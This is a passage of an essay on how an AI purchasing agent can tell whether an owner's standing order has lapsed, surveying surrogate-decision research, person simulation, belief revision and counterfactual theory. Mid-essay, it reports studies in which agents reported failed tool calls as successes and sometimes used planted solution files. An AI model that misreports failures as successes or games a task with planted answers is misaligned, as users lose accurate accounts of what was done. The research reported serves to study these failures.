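More recent work on rewards is split on whether to treat what people ask for as evidence of what they want. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) still models the stated reward as a stand-in for a true one that the agent doesn't know. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) takes the terms of the reward from objectives people state at the start, then narrows down the weights by asking them to compare outcomes. By contrast, *RDA* (2026) defines a good reward as one that makes a robot's behaviour match the instruction. This definition is reasonable for an instruction that still applies, but it gives an agent no way to discover that an instruction has lapsed.

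### How well relatives predict patients

An agent needs realistic numbers for its issuance model, and people are often worse at predicting each other's choices than they expect. The best-studied case is medicine. When patients can no longer decide for themselves, most US states direct doctors to a surrogate, often the next of kin, who should choose what the patient would have chosen. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* separates the "Counterfactual question" of what the patient would have chosen from the moral claim that doctors should act on the answer.

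Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, summarise their 2006 review of 16 studies with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. Researchers asked the patients which treatments they would want in hypothetical situations, such as being in a coma after a stroke. The surrogates separately guessed the patients' answers and were right about 68% of the time. Surrogates chosen by the patients did no better than relatives assigned by law, and several studies found that doctors did worse.

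They then compared the surrogates, who had known the patients for years, with a simple rule based on what most Americans want. The rule predicts that patients want life-saving treatment if they have at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards, and otherwise don't. In the scenarios where a comparison was possible, the surrogates were no more accurate than the rule: they were right 78.4% of the time and the rule 78.5%. Both figures are above 68% because these scenarios were easier.

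Raw accuracy can also be misleading when nearly everyone gives the same answer. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, a paper on acute stroke, surrogates correctly predicted 96% of the time whether patients would want a clot-dissolving drug or no treatment. But 195 of the 200 patients wanted the drug, so predicting yes for everyone would have been right 97.5% of the time. Across all four scenarios, agreement was 76.5%, but kappa ranged only from −0.02 to 0.18, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

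Later reviews have found much the same. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* reports a median agreement of 71%, ranging from 33% to 100%. The evidence conflicts on whether talking beforehand helps. In a 1997 study included in that review, surrogates who had listened to the patient discuss their values with a researcher did better than those who hadn't, but *I Wish I Knew* cites research in which earlier discussions made little difference. People may talk about death in general without discussing the treatment that later comes up.

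Surrogates' predictions may also partly reflect their own wishes. *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* finds that surrogates believe they should follow their partner's wishes but can't entirely set aside their own, and suggests that some errors come from differences in how people feel about risk. An agent with strong views on stock-keeping could likewise mistake its own caution for the owner's.

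### Predicting patients by machine

Since a simple rule did as well as relatives, several researchers have proposed building a better one. Annette Rid and David Wendler suggested a "patient preference predictor" that would use surveys to estimate what people like the patient want. Critics objected that such a predictor ignores the patient's own reasons. In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026), Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues defend their alternative, a language model trained further on material by or about the individual patient. They haven't yet finished and tested a detailed prototype.

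Georg Starke and Ralf Jox doubted that such a personal predictor would work soon, but they have since helped build something similar with other machine-learning methods. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether each would want resuscitation if their heart stopped. One version used only demographic data, another added what a medical record would probably contain, and a third added more about the person's preferences. All three were more accurate than the participants' partners, and the best reached 70.6%.

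Other studies give a model examples of the person's earlier choices. Cheng, in *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, reports that GPT-4 predicted patients' choices between treatments with about 70% accuracy. In an experiment that varied the number of examples, accuracy rose from 53% with five to 64% with ten and then levelled off. In *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), language models improved little or not at all after seeing about 20 of a person's decisions on who should receive a kidney. A small neural network fitted to the same examples reached about 82% accuracy in one version of the task and 76% in another, so the examples contained useful information that the language models didn't use. An agent with a few years of purchase records may therefore do better to fit a simple statistical model to them than to paste them into a prompt.

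### Simulating a particular person

*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) describes an attempt to simulate individual people. An AI interviewer talked to 1,052 US adults for about two hours each, and the participants also completed surveys. In the newest version of the study, Claude Opus 5.5 imitated each person and answered questions that the person had answered separately. On a long-running survey of social attitudes, it matched 60.4% of answers with only demographic facts, 69.4% with the interview, and 72.8% with both the interview and the surveys. Giving everyone the most common answer would have matched 59.3%. Participants who retook the survey two weeks later repeated only 79.5% of their own answers, so the best simulation closed about two thirds of the gap between the most-common-answer baseline and participants'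 consistency with themselves.

The extra information didn't improve predictions in games with real payments. Predictions from the interview and surveys were off by an average of 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.28 when predicting the group average for everyone. An umbrella order is a decision about money, so an agent shouldn't expect to predict it as accurately as the owner's views on religion or politics.

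Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, report weaker results. They built "digital twins" of survey participants from each person's answers to more than 500 questions, then ran 19 new studies on both the people and the twins. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the twins' accuracy was 0.748, compared with 0.734 for the same language model without any personal information and 0.629 for random answers. The correlation between a twin's answers and its human's was about 0.20, compared with 0.08 without personal information, so the twins were somewhat better at telling people apart than the accuracy figures suggest.

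Park and colleagues' newer simulations were more individual. Those based on interviews and surveys matched the real person 73% of the time, compared with 64% for a generic simulation. But *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) warns that a model can still have a low average error just by staying close to what people usually say. *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (Jia, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) found that personas built from people's survey histories helped match the spread of answers in a group but were still limited at predicting individuals. A simulation of the owner may therefore give a typical shopkeeper's answer instead of this owner's.

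### Prediction or counterfactual?

Almost all of these studies test only prediction. The surrogates answer a question about a hypothetical situation, but researchers compare their guesses with what the patient said while well, because they can't find out what an unconscious patient would have chosen. The patient predictors have the same limit. According to *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026), tests of digital twins also mainly establish how well they predict answers that researchers held back.

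Park and colleagues came closer by repeating five published experiments with both the participants and their simulations. In such an experiment, groups see different versions of a situation, and the difference between their responses shows how much the change matters on average. The simulations ranked the five effects well but overstated them by a median factor of 4.9, even with the interviews and surveys. This is a serious problem for the test, which depends on how much the news lowers the chance of the order. If an agent's simulated owner overreacts to news, the agent will decide that too many orders have lapsed.

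The nearest match to the umbrella case is *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (Pohl, Mehta and colleagues, 2026), a study of how individuals react to new information. In the study, 391 people in the UK gave their views on three topics, such as a universal basic income. Each person read three Reddit comments on a topic and then gave their view again. Six language models had to predict the second view from the first view, the comments, and the person's familiarity with the topic, demographics and personality scores.

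Five of the six models showed no consistent lean in either direction when they were given each person's real first view. Their predictions were still off by an average of 0.64 to 0.82 of a step on a five-position scale, and the remaining model's by 0.90. The models predicted that people would change their minds more often than they did, and by smaller amounts. Their predictions of which comments people would find convincing had almost no relation to what people said. When the models also had to predict the first view, all six failed. Leaving out the demographic and personality details made no consistent difference in the three models where Pohl and colleagues tried it.

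Even this differs slightly from the counterfactual in the test. The participants had already stated a view, and some may have stuck to it to be consistent, whereas in the test the owner hears the news before she commits herself. But the umbrella agent does have the equivalent of a first view, which is the order itself.

### Which evidence to trust

The best evidence is a reason the owner gave for this order. If she said "for the festival stall", the probability of that reason is close to 1 and the answer to the test falls from 0.24 to about 0.05. If she said "for the hotel", the answer is close to 1. Such a reason is much more useful here than the general accounts of people's lives and values that Park and colleagues mostly collected in their interviews.

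The agent can next look at how she reacted to similar news. If the council called off a street market last spring and she cut her order for folding chairs from 80 to 20, the agent has seen her make the kind of decision it now has to predict. Such records are rare, and the agent has to judge whether chairs are similar enough to umbrellas for the comparison to hold. In Pohl and colleagues' study, how far people changed their views depended on both the topic and their initial views.

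Past instructions are easier to find but less informative, because most of them will come from years when nothing went wrong. If the principal ordered 500 umbrellas in each of five festival years, that suggests she buys them for the festival, but it doesn't show what she does when there isn't one. The agent would learn more from one year in which she placed the same order without a festival than from all five.

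Evidence of what people in the owner's position usually want comes last. It is a sensible starting point, and the rule that matched the surrogates used nothing else. An agent could use it to set the 0.5 for each reason before looking at anything the owner has said or done. But it gives the same answer for every shop in town, including the one with an order from the hotel.

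## Why the test is costly to run

The agent in the last section already knew which piece of news to test. A real purchasing agent would have to find the festival story among everything else it read that week, work out what the owner would have said, and decide how often to repeat the test. This takes time and computing power, and an agent that does too little of it will fail to notice when some instructions have lapsed.

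### Noticing that a fact matters

Suppose an agent has 200 open instructions and reads 500 new facts a day, including emails, prices and search results. Testing every fact against every instruction would take 100,000 runs a day, nearly all of them on irrelevant facts, such as a supplier's new logo. The agent can't simply skip these facts, because it has to consider each one at least briefly to tell that it is irrelevant.

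This is a form of the frame problem, which John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969. To represent actions in logic, they also had to state what each action leaves unchanged. For example, to prove that one person could phone another, they had to assume that someone who has a telephone still has it after looking up a number. With n actions and m changeable facts, they might need as many as m × n such statements. Logicians have since found shorter ways to write them, but philosophers use the name for the broader puzzle of how a reasoner can ignore what doesn't matter without examining it first. Daniel Dennett imagined a robot that has to rescue its battery from a room with a bomb in it. The bomb goes off while the robot is still outside, working through thousands of implications to identify the irrelevant ones and ignore them.

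### Checking what the instruction takes for granted

The agent can save work by listing an instruction's presuppositions once, when the instruction arrives, and comparing each new fact with the list. The umbrella order presupposes that the supplier still sells umbrellas, that they cost $8, that the shop has $4,000 to spend, and that someone can take delivery. The agent runs the full test only if a new fact casts doubt on one of these. It can dismiss most facts quickly, without imagining how the owner would respond.

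Under the look-or-ask standard of Zhao and colleagues, an agent that doubts such a claim should look it up if a search can settle it and ask the user if not. In their experiment with Sophia Silva's flight and 15 similar tasks, whether agents went ahead depended heavily on what their tools displayed. The table gives the share of runs in which they went ahead.

| What the search returned | Earlier agents | Newest Claude and GPT models |
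|---|---|---|
| The only matching record | 80% | 96–100% |
| One of two records, with no sign of the other | 79% | 93–100% |
| One of two records, with a note that others may match | 79% | 3–14% |
| One of two records, with a count of two | 54% | 0% |
| Both records | 20% | 0% |

Most of the earlier agents could report the count when the researchers asked about it separately, yet most of those still went ahead in at least a quarter of their runs. Agents rarely went ahead after opening the second record, but did so in about three quarters of the runs in which they hadn't opened it. When the researchers raised gpt-oss-120b's reasoning effort from low to high, the share of runs in which it opened the second record rose from under 10% to over 90%.

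But more thinking doesn't help if nothing points to a problem. Zhao and colleagues prove that an agent will act before asking a question equally often whether one record exists or two, if everything it can look up is the same in both cases. They also ran a simulated shop in which two customers had the same name and zip code. When the lookup tool returned the wrong customer first, two of the newest models changed the wrong account in about one conversation in five. A tool that asked for a street address before returning any account prevented this, provided the customer knew the address and gave it truthfully.

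The screen would also miss the town's decision about the festival. That decision doesn't affect the supplier, the price, the money or the delivery, so every item on the agent's list still holds. The agent would list "The festival will take place" only if it had already guessed why the owner wants umbrellas, which takes an issuance model. It is therefore worth using that model once, when the order arrives, to add the likely reasons to the list.

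Even a longer list has gaps. Suppose the café next door closes down and offers the shop 500 umbrellas at $1 each. The owner would not have ordered at $8 if she had known about this offer, but none of the assumptions behind her order has turned out to be false. The agent can also miss facts that matter only in combination. The umbrellas might still arrive in time if the supplier delivers two days late, or if the town moves the festival two days earlier, but not if both happen.

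### Consequences that nobody mentions

*STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI systems notice when a new remark undermines an old one without contradicting it. In the paper's example, a user says they enjoy cycling to work every day. Months later, the user mentions a broken leg and asks how to recover. The user doesn't mention the commute again, but an assistant that now recommends a cycling route has missed the obvious implication that the user can't currently cycle.

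The benchmark has 400 such scenarios, which experts reviewed and edited. The two remarks appear in a history of mostly unrelated conversations, up to 150,000 tokens (short pieces of text) long. The researchers ask three questions about each scenario. One is direct, such as whether the user still cycles to work. Another assumes the old fact, for example by requesting a bicycle maintenance plan "since the user rides a bike every day". The last mentions neither remark and asks for a commute plan for the week.

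The best existing model they tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 55.2% correctly. Its results varied a great deal with the type of question:

| Question | The new remark concerns the same fact | The new remark affects the old fact indirectly |
|---|---|---|
| Asks directly whether the old fact holds | 92% | 69% |
| Assumes that it holds | 30% | 14% |
| Mentions neither remark | 71% | 55% |

So the model could usually tell that a fact was out of date when someone asked, but tended to go along with a request that assumed the fact was still true. The umbrella order is most like the last kind of question, since it mentions neither the festival nor the cancellation. An order to renew the user's cycling insurance would be more like the middle kind, where the model did worst.

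These models date from early 2026 or before, and newer ones may do better. A few of the "errors" may also be reasonable caution. In one example, a user who lives in Portland later finds a bark scorpion in a boot during relentless dry heat. This is supposed to show that the user has moved, but the user could be on holiday.

Chao and colleagues also looked inside LightMem, a system that stores notes from past conversations and retrieves them later. For the first two types of question, it retrieved the new remark in 77.5% of cases. Even when it did, it failed on 56.1% of the direct questions and 99.0% of those that assumed the old fact. The trouble began when the new remark arrived. LightMem often retrieved the old remark for comparison, but flagged only 3.3% of those old notes for updating.

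The paper's own prototype, CUPMEM, does more work when a remark arrives. It searches the areas of the user's life that the remark might affect and marks old notes there as current, stale or uncertain. If the user mentions moving house, for instance, it would check its notes about the commute. With GPT-4o-mini as the underlying model, accuracy rose from 8.7% to 68.0%. This is a practical response to the frame problem, because the system looks only where consequences are likely. But it must run the search each time something changes, whether or not anyone later asks about the commute. It also still scored only 32% and 43% on the questions that mentioned neither remark.

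### Seeing a fact and not using it

An agent can also see the decisive fact and fail to act on it. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) planted complete solutions in agents' working environments. On a benchmark of command-line tasks, agents came across the solution file in 79–81% of runs but opened or used it in only 37–50%. On AppWorld, a set of everyday tasks such as managing email and calendars, agents in over 90% of runs saw documentation for a command that would return the full solution, but they called it in fewer than 7% of runs.

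Some agents may have avoided the solutions because using them looked like cheating, but that probably isn't the whole explanation. On the command-line tasks, gpt-oss-120b used the planted file in 11% of runs at low reasoning effort and 37% at high effort, and more reasoning would not obviously make a model that avoids cheating more likely to cheat.

Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *When Successful Strategies Fail*, avoid this ambiguity. They took command-line tasks that an agent had solved and changed something the solution relied on, such as a folder the agent could write to, while keeping the task solvable. GPT-5.5 recognised that something had changed in 80.6% of runs and Grok-4.20 in 80.0%, but GPT-5.5 revised its strategy in 77.5% of runs, compared with 47.1% for Grok-4.20. When the researchers described the change in the instructions, the models they tested recovered 71.7%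 of their lost performance on average. This suggests that the models could often cope with the change when told about it, but struggled to discover it or see what it meant.

Past success can make this worse. Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Experience Rot*, had agents schedule a calendar event, then renamed the participants field from "attendees" to "guests" before the next request. The tool's description gave the new name, but experienced agents often used the old one. The calendar accepted the request and stored an event with nobody invited. Across changes like this, all shown in the tool's description, experienced agents succeeded in 49% of runs, while agents new to the task nearly always succeeded. The experienced agents also reported nearly all of their failures as successes.

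The setup was harsh because the services accepted wrong requests without an error message, but a supplier will also accept an order for 500 umbrellas without asking about the festival. An agent that has placed the same order successfully for five years may be less likely to check than one placing it for the first time. Xu and colleagues found that checking the result afterwards worked but took more than twice as many calls to the model. For the umbrellas, checking afterwards would be too late, so the agent would have to make the extra effort before it pays.

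### Working out the answer

Once the agent has picked out the festival news, it still has to evaluate the counterfactual. How hard this is depends on how the agent represents what it knows.

Suppose the agent keeps a list of sentences in logic, such as "the festival is on" and "if the festival is on, a crowd will come". *How Hard is it to Revise a Belief Base?* (Nebel, 1996) describes the Ramsey test, a standard way to evaluate "if A, then B" against such a list. The agent changes the list as little as possible to add A without contradiction, then checks whether B follows.

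Deciding which change is smallest is the hard part. If the agent supposes that no crowd will come, it has to drop either the festival or the rule about crowds, and the list doesn't indicate which. Ten independent conflicts like this allow 2¹⁰ = 1,024 minimal repairs. On one common approach, B has to follow from all of them for the counterfactual to hold.

Eiter and Gottlob (1992), in *On the Complexity of Propositional Knowledge Base Revision, Updates, and Counterfactuals*, analysed several ways of making such changes. Most turned out to be complete for a class of problems called Π₂ᵖ, meaning that they are as hard as anything in that class. Computer scientists expect the hardest problems in Π₂ᵖ to stay hard even for a machine that could solve any NP problem in one step. (NP problems are those whose solutions are easy to check, such as drawing up a timetable without clashes.)

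A year later, *The Complexity of Nested Counterfactuals and Iterated Knowledge Base Revisions* (Eiter and Gottlob, 1993) considered chains of the form "if p, then if q, then r". An agent might need one to ask whether, had the owner known about the festival, she would still have ordered if the supplier had then cut its price. Evaluating these chains is also Π₂ᵖ-complete. If they may contain negated counterfactuals, the problem becomes PSPACE-complete, making it one of the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory and unlimited time.

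Causal models give a much more encouraging result. *On the Complexity of Counterfactual Reasoning* (Han, Chen and Darwiche, 2022) compares counterfactuals with ordinary questions, such as how likely the owner is to order 500 umbrellas, assuming a model in which every dependence and probability is specified. To answer a counterfactual, the agent makes a second copy of the model. One copy represents what happened and the other what would have happened. The copies share their hidden factors, so the owner is the same in both.

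The time ordinary inference takes depends mainly on the model's treewidth, w, a measure of how densely its parts are connected. With standard methods, that time grows exponentially with w. Han and colleagues prove that the doubled model has a treewidth of at most 2w + 1. If every variable is yes-or-no and w is 5, the largest table in the ordinary calculation has 2⁶ = 64 entries, and the largest in the counterfactual calculation has at most 2¹² = 4,096, which is 64 squared. Answering a counterfactual question therefore takes at most roughly the square of the number of steps an ordinary question takes. In Han and colleagues' tests on random models, the gap was often much smaller.

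These results are compatible. Eiter and Gottlob show how hard a counterfactual can be to evaluate in the worst case, whereas Han and colleagues show how much harder it is than an ordinary question about the same model. If the model is so densely connected that even ordinary questions are infeasible to answer, Han and colleagues' result doesn't make counterfactuals feasible.

The agent also starts with different information, because a causal model already specifies which facts depend on which, whereas with a list of sentences the agent has to search for what to give up. Nebel's survey supports this explanation. If the agent ranks all its beliefs in a strict order of which to drop first, and writes them as simple rules of the form "if these things are true, then so is this", it can work out the answer in polynomial time, which computer scientists usually treat as manageable.

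The umbrella agent could probably write its rules that way, but it has to guess the probabilities, so it doesn't have a fully specified model of the owner. An agent built on a language model may skip both kinds of calculation and directly predict what the owner would say. That takes about as much computation as any other response, but it doesn't guarantee that the answer follows from the agent's information.

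### Which fact made the difference

By Friday the agent may have 20 new facts that passed the screen. To find every combination that would have changed the owner's mind, it might have to test 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 subsets. Testing the facts one at a time takes only 20 runs but misses combinations such as the late delivery and the earlier festival.

The test requires none of this. The agent asks only one question, because the imagined owner learns all 20 facts at once, including any that offset others, as a forecast of rain may offset the festival news.

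If the order has lapsed, the agent may still want to know which facts made it lapse, perhaps to double-check them or explain itself to the owner later. It can remove the facts one by one, putting back any whose removal changes the answer. After 20 more runs, the facts that remain are enough to make the order lapse. If no fact ever counts in favour of the order, no smaller part of that set would be enough. With the rain forecast among the facts, a smaller part might be.

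A single question can confirm that the order stands without the agent realising that the order now depends on the rain. If the forecast changes on Thursday evening, the agent needs to run the test again, even though nobody has mentioned the festival since Wednesday.

### How often to reconsider

*Robots with the Best of Intentions* (Parsons, Pettersson and colleagues, 1999) describes an ideal agent as one that deliberates exactly when doing so would change its intentions. No agent can follow this rule perfectly, because it would have to know the result of deliberating before it began. It can only approximate the rule.

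Kinny and Georgeff (1991), in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, compared policies for when an agent should reconsider its plan, using a simulated grid where targets appeared and disappeared. Bold agents finished their current plan before reconsidering, while cautious agents reconsidered at every opportunity. The cautious agents did worse when the grid changed slowly, because they wasted time rethinking plans that were still good, but they did better when it changed quickly, because the bold agents kept heading for targets that had gone.

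A purchasing agent may need to be bold about some instructions and cautious about others. The price of silver can change by the minute, while a hotel's standing order for soap may stay the same for years. The stakes also matter. Let p be the chance that the instruction has lapsed since the last check, L the loss from carrying it out anyway, and c the cost of checking. If a check would reliably catch the lapse, it is worth making when

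p × L > c

If the umbrellas would resell for $1,000 without the festival, L is $3,000. A 50-cent check is then worth running when the chance that the order has lapsed is more than 1 in 6,000. If a mistaken order for paper clips would waste only $5, the chance would have to be more than 10%.

But under the formula, the agent can check the umbrella order once, just before paying on Friday, instead of every hour. Nothing irreversible happens before then, and that check will catch anything an earlier one would have caught. In the version with a deposit, the agent needs to check on both Monday and Friday. If it checks only before irreversible steps, the agent with 200 instructions runs the test a few hundred times in all, instead of 100,000 times a day. The reduction is smaller for an agent that takes many small irreversible steps, such as sending messages or deleting files.

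Waiting until the last moment is also a problem, because it leaves the agent less time to reach the owner. An agent that notices the festival news on Wednesday has two days to try, whereas one that first considers it on Friday afternoon may have an hour. It therefore makes sense to run the quick screen all week and save the full test for when the screen finds something or a payment is due.

Parsons and colleagues divide the work in a similar way in a simulated robot called Milou, which collects potato crisps from two rooms and takes them to a laboratory. Ten times a second, its navigation system scores how well the current plan suits the situation. A separate deliberating system reconsiders the robot's intentions when that score falls or when the robot makes progress towards its goal. When Milou finds the door to room A closed, the only other route is a cluttered corridor. The score drops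 to 0.2, and the deliberating system sends Milou to room B first. Later the door is still closed and the score drops again, but nothing else is left to fetch, so Milou takes the corridor.

Parsons and colleagues acknowledge that the deliberating system can't recognise new opportunities, such as a shortcut through a newly opened door, because the navigation system doesn't report them. An umbrella agent with a similar screen would react at once to news that its supplier had gone bankrupt, but might not consider the café's $1 umbrellas until it ran the full test on Friday.

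## Why the answer is hard to know

Even with unlimited computing power, the umbrella agent might not learn whether the owner would have placed the order. Two owners can behave identically in every observed situation and still differ in what they would have done in others. For some owners, there may be no definite answer.

### What behaviour leaves open

The agent estimated 0.24 by assuming that the news never makes ordering more likely. That could be wrong. An owner whose storeroom is full of sun hats for the festival might have space for 500 umbrellas only if the festival is cancelled and the hats go back.

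Without the assumption, the agent knows how many of the 1,000 imagined owners would order with and without the news, but not whether they are the same people. Of the 500 festival owners, 200 would order without the news and 10 would order knowing it. Anywhere from none to all of those 10 could be among the 200. Of the 500 owners buying stock, 50 would order without the news and 50 would order knowing it, and these two groups could overlap completely, partly or not at all. So of the 250 owners who placed the order, anywhere from 0 to 60 would also have placed it knowing the news. Dividing by 250 gives a range from 0 to 0.24.

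The general rule needs only two probabilities. Let p be the chance that an owner orders without the news and q the chance that she orders knowing it. Then

max(0, p + q − 1) ≤ P(she would order either way) ≤ min(p, q)

The overlap between two groups can't be larger than the smaller group, which gives the upper limit. If the sizes of the two groups add up to more than the whole population, the groups must overlap by at least the excess, which gives the lower limit. Dividing both limits by p, the share of owners who ordered, gives the range for an owner who did order.

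| Reason for buying | p | q | Would order either way | Answer to the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Festival | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0 to 0.02 | 0 to 0.05 |
| Stock | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 to 0.10 | 0 to 1 |

Weighting the two rows by 0.8 and 0.2, the agent's probabilities for each reason, gives 0 to 0.24 again.

Tian and Pearl (2000), in *Probabilities of Causation*, derived limits of this kind and showed that nobody can tighten them without stronger assumptions. They studied questions such as whether a patient would have escaped a disease without exposure to some chemical, which often come up in lawsuits. Their "probability of necessity" is the chance that an outcome would not have happened without its cause, given that both happened. Here the cause is the owner's ignorance of the cancellation, and the probability that she ordered only because of it is between 0.76 and 1.

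In the umbrella case this uncertainty matters little, because even the top of the range is well below a half. The supplier's new logo is harder to judge because it changes neither probability, so p equals q in both rows and the range runs from 0 to 1. The figures allow for the possibility that every owner who ordered would have refused on seeing the logo, while an equal number of others would have changed their minds the opposite way. The agent can dismiss the logo only because it knows something about how people choose umbrellas.

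The range is narrower for predictable people. Suppose an owner would give an order with probability 0.95 if she heard some piece of news, and with the same probability if she didn't. The probability that she would give it in both cases is then at least 0.90, so the answer to the test is at least 0.90/0.95, or about 0.95.

### Why more data doesn't settle it

Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020) prove that the problem is general in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*. They divide causal questions into three layers: what we can see, what would happen if we intervened, and what would have happened if a past case had gone differently. They show that the lower layers almost never settle every question in the layer above.

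One of their examples, about a patient who took a treatment and died, can be adapted to two towns of umbrella buyers. In the first town, half the owners order whether or not they hear the news, and the other half never order. In the second, half order only if they haven't heard the news, and half only if they have. If a researcher told the news to a random half of the owners in each town, 50% of every group would order, so the towns would look identical. But in the first town, an owner who ordered without hearing the news would certainly have ordered if she had heard it, while in the second she certainly would not have.

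"Almost never" here means that a causal model picked at random, from any smooth distribution over the possible models, has zero probability of being an exception. So for nearly every model, another model matches it in every observation and experiment but disagrees about some counterfactual. Bareinboim and colleagues add that no amount of computing time, memory, or observational or experimental data can settle the disagreement. They also warn against reading the theorem as a general impossibility result, because a suitable assumption about the mechanism can supply the missing information. For example, assuming that the news never makes ordering more likely rules out the second town.

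It would be simpler to run the same owner's decision twice, once with the news and once without. But nobody can both treat and not treat the same patient, as Shpitser and Pearl (2007) point out in *What Counterfactuals Can Be Tested*. Raghavan and Bareinboim (2025), in *Counterfactual Realizability*, make this a formal constraint: an individual can go through a given causal mechanism only once. An owner who hears the news after ordering and then chooses again is already a slightly different person, with an order to defend. (A principal that is itself a computer program may be an exception, since an engineer could restore its earlier state and run it again.)

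Experiments can still test some counterfactuals. A researcher can sometimes record what people were about to choose and then assign them something else. In another of Raghavan and Bareinboim's examples, auditors want to know whether an AI system that issues speeding tickets is biased against certain car colours. They recolour a car in the traffic footage, which changes the colour the system detects but not how fast the driver went.

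The umbrella test requires more than this, because it needs one decision by one person under two states of knowledge. A follow-up paper, *Causal Identification from Counterfactual Data* (Raghavan and Bareinboim, 2026), proves that counterfactuals such experiments can't measure directly also can't be calculated exactly from their results, unless the researcher assumes more about the mechanisms. The results can still narrow the range of possible values.

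Maringgele and Etesami (2026), in *Optimal Experiments for Partial Causal Effect Identification*, study how far a researcher can guarantee in advance to narrow the range of possible values for a causal effect. In their example, observation alone leaves a range 0.6 wide for the probability that a treatment determines a patient's outcome. Adding one experiment guarantees a width of at most 0.5, and adding two guarantees at most 0.4. They treat an assumption about the mechanism as another option the researcher can choose, with its own cost.

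For a purchasing agent, the easiest of those options is to get a sentence from the owner. If she says "for the festival stall" when she gives the order, the range shrinks from 0–0.24 to 0–0.05, even without the added assumption. If she says "buy nothing if there's no festival", the agent doesn't need the test. The agent could also ask her, after taking the order, what would change it. Her answer would still be a prediction about herself, but she is better placed to make it than the agent will be on Friday.

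### When neither answer is true

In the cases so far, the owner either would or would not have ordered, and the agent couldn't tell which. Now suppose an owner was buying partly for the festival and partly because $8 was a good price, so that news of the cancellation would have left her evenly torn about whether to order.

Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis, whose account of counterfactuals helped fix the wording of the test, disagreed about such cases. Stalnaker accepted the principle that, for any supposition, either a given thing would have happened or it would not have, and Lewis rejected it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Debates over Counterfactual Principles* calls this principle "conditional excluded middle".

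Lewis used Quine's example of two composers, Bizet, who was French, and Verdi, who was Italian. It doesn't seem true that if they had been compatriots, Bizet would have been Italian, or that Verdi would have been French, because neither possibility is closer to the actual world. Stalnaker replied that the example only shows that "closest world" is vague. Each way of making it precise makes one of the claims true, but nothing determines which way is right.

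A fair coin that nobody ever flips provides a good argument for Stalnaker. Most people would say there is a 50% chance that it would have landed heads if flipped, and a 50% chance that it would have landed tails. Since both can't be true, the probability that one or the other is true is 100%. That is hard to explain if both are false, as Lewis thought.

The dispute affects whether the agent should treat the order as still in force. On Lewis's view, "she would have given the same order" is false of the torn owner, and so is "she would not have given it". Her order has lapsed if the falsity of the first claim is enough, but it stands if the second claim must be true. Under the one-sentence test, the order has probably lapsed "if not", which could mean either.

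*Was Quine right about subjunctive conditionals?* argues that counterfactuals have no objective truth values, and notes that even Lewis and Stalnaker admitted that counterfactuals depend on context and are often indeterminate. Alan Hájek thinks most ordinary counterfactuals are false. As Kocurek explains in *Does Chance Undermine Would?*, Hájek argues that if something had even a tiny chance of not happening, it is false that it would have happened. There is always some chance that an owner would have mistyped the quantity or forgotten to place the order, so an agent that applied Hájek's view to the test would conclude that no order still applies after any news, including the news about the logo.

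Kocurek argues that such claims are unsettled rather than false, like most claims about the future. If someone says the shop will open tomorrow, a small risk of fire tonight doesn't make the statement false.

The agent can avoid most of this by working with probabilities. Even Hájek accepts claims of the form "if she had known, there would have been a 50% chance that she ordered". But the agent shouldn't round a high probability up to a plain yes. Kocurek describes a coin that lands heads 99.99% of the time. If that made "it would land heads" true of each of a billion flips, it would follow that all billion would land heads, which is almost impossible. Likewise, if an agent holds 200 independent instructions and each is 99% likely to stand, the chance that all 200 stand is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%.

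A probability of 0.5 can mean that the owner had a firm view the agent doesn't know, which her old emails might reveal. It can also mean that she would have been torn, in which case the emails can only confirm that, and further searching wastes time. She can prevent the problem by adding a tie-breaker to her instructions, such as "if in doubt, don't spend the money".

### When the principal is a committee

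Suppose three partners own the shop and decide by majority vote. Two voted for the umbrellas, one because of the festival and the other because of the hotel, and the third voted against. If they had known that the festival was cancelled, the first partner would have voted against the order and it would have failed. Yet the partners never agreed that the umbrellas were for the festival, and the minutes may record only the vote. To apply the test, the agent needs the voting rule and an issuance model for each partner.

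Even that may not be enough. Suppose that, knowing the news, the partners would rank the options like this:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partner A | 500 umbrellas | 150 umbrellas | None |
| Partner B | 150 umbrellas | None | 500 umbrellas |
| Partner C | None | 500 umbrellas | 150 umbrellas |

Majorities of the three partners prefer 500 to 150, 150 to none, and none to 500. The Marquis de Condorcet described cycles like this in 1785. If the partners first choose between 500 and 150, and then compare the winner with buying none, they buy none. If they first choose between 150 and none, they end up with 500. If they first choose between 500 and none, they end up with 150. Even an agent that knew all of each partner's preferences couldn't say what the three would have chosen without knowing the order of the votes.

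Frank Easterbrook, then a law professor and later a judge, raised this problem for legislatures in his 1983 article *Statutes' Domains*. He argued that individual members may have intentions, but the legislature as a whole produces only outcomes, which depend partly on who controls the agenda. This makes it risky to infer what a legislature would have done about a question it never voted on.

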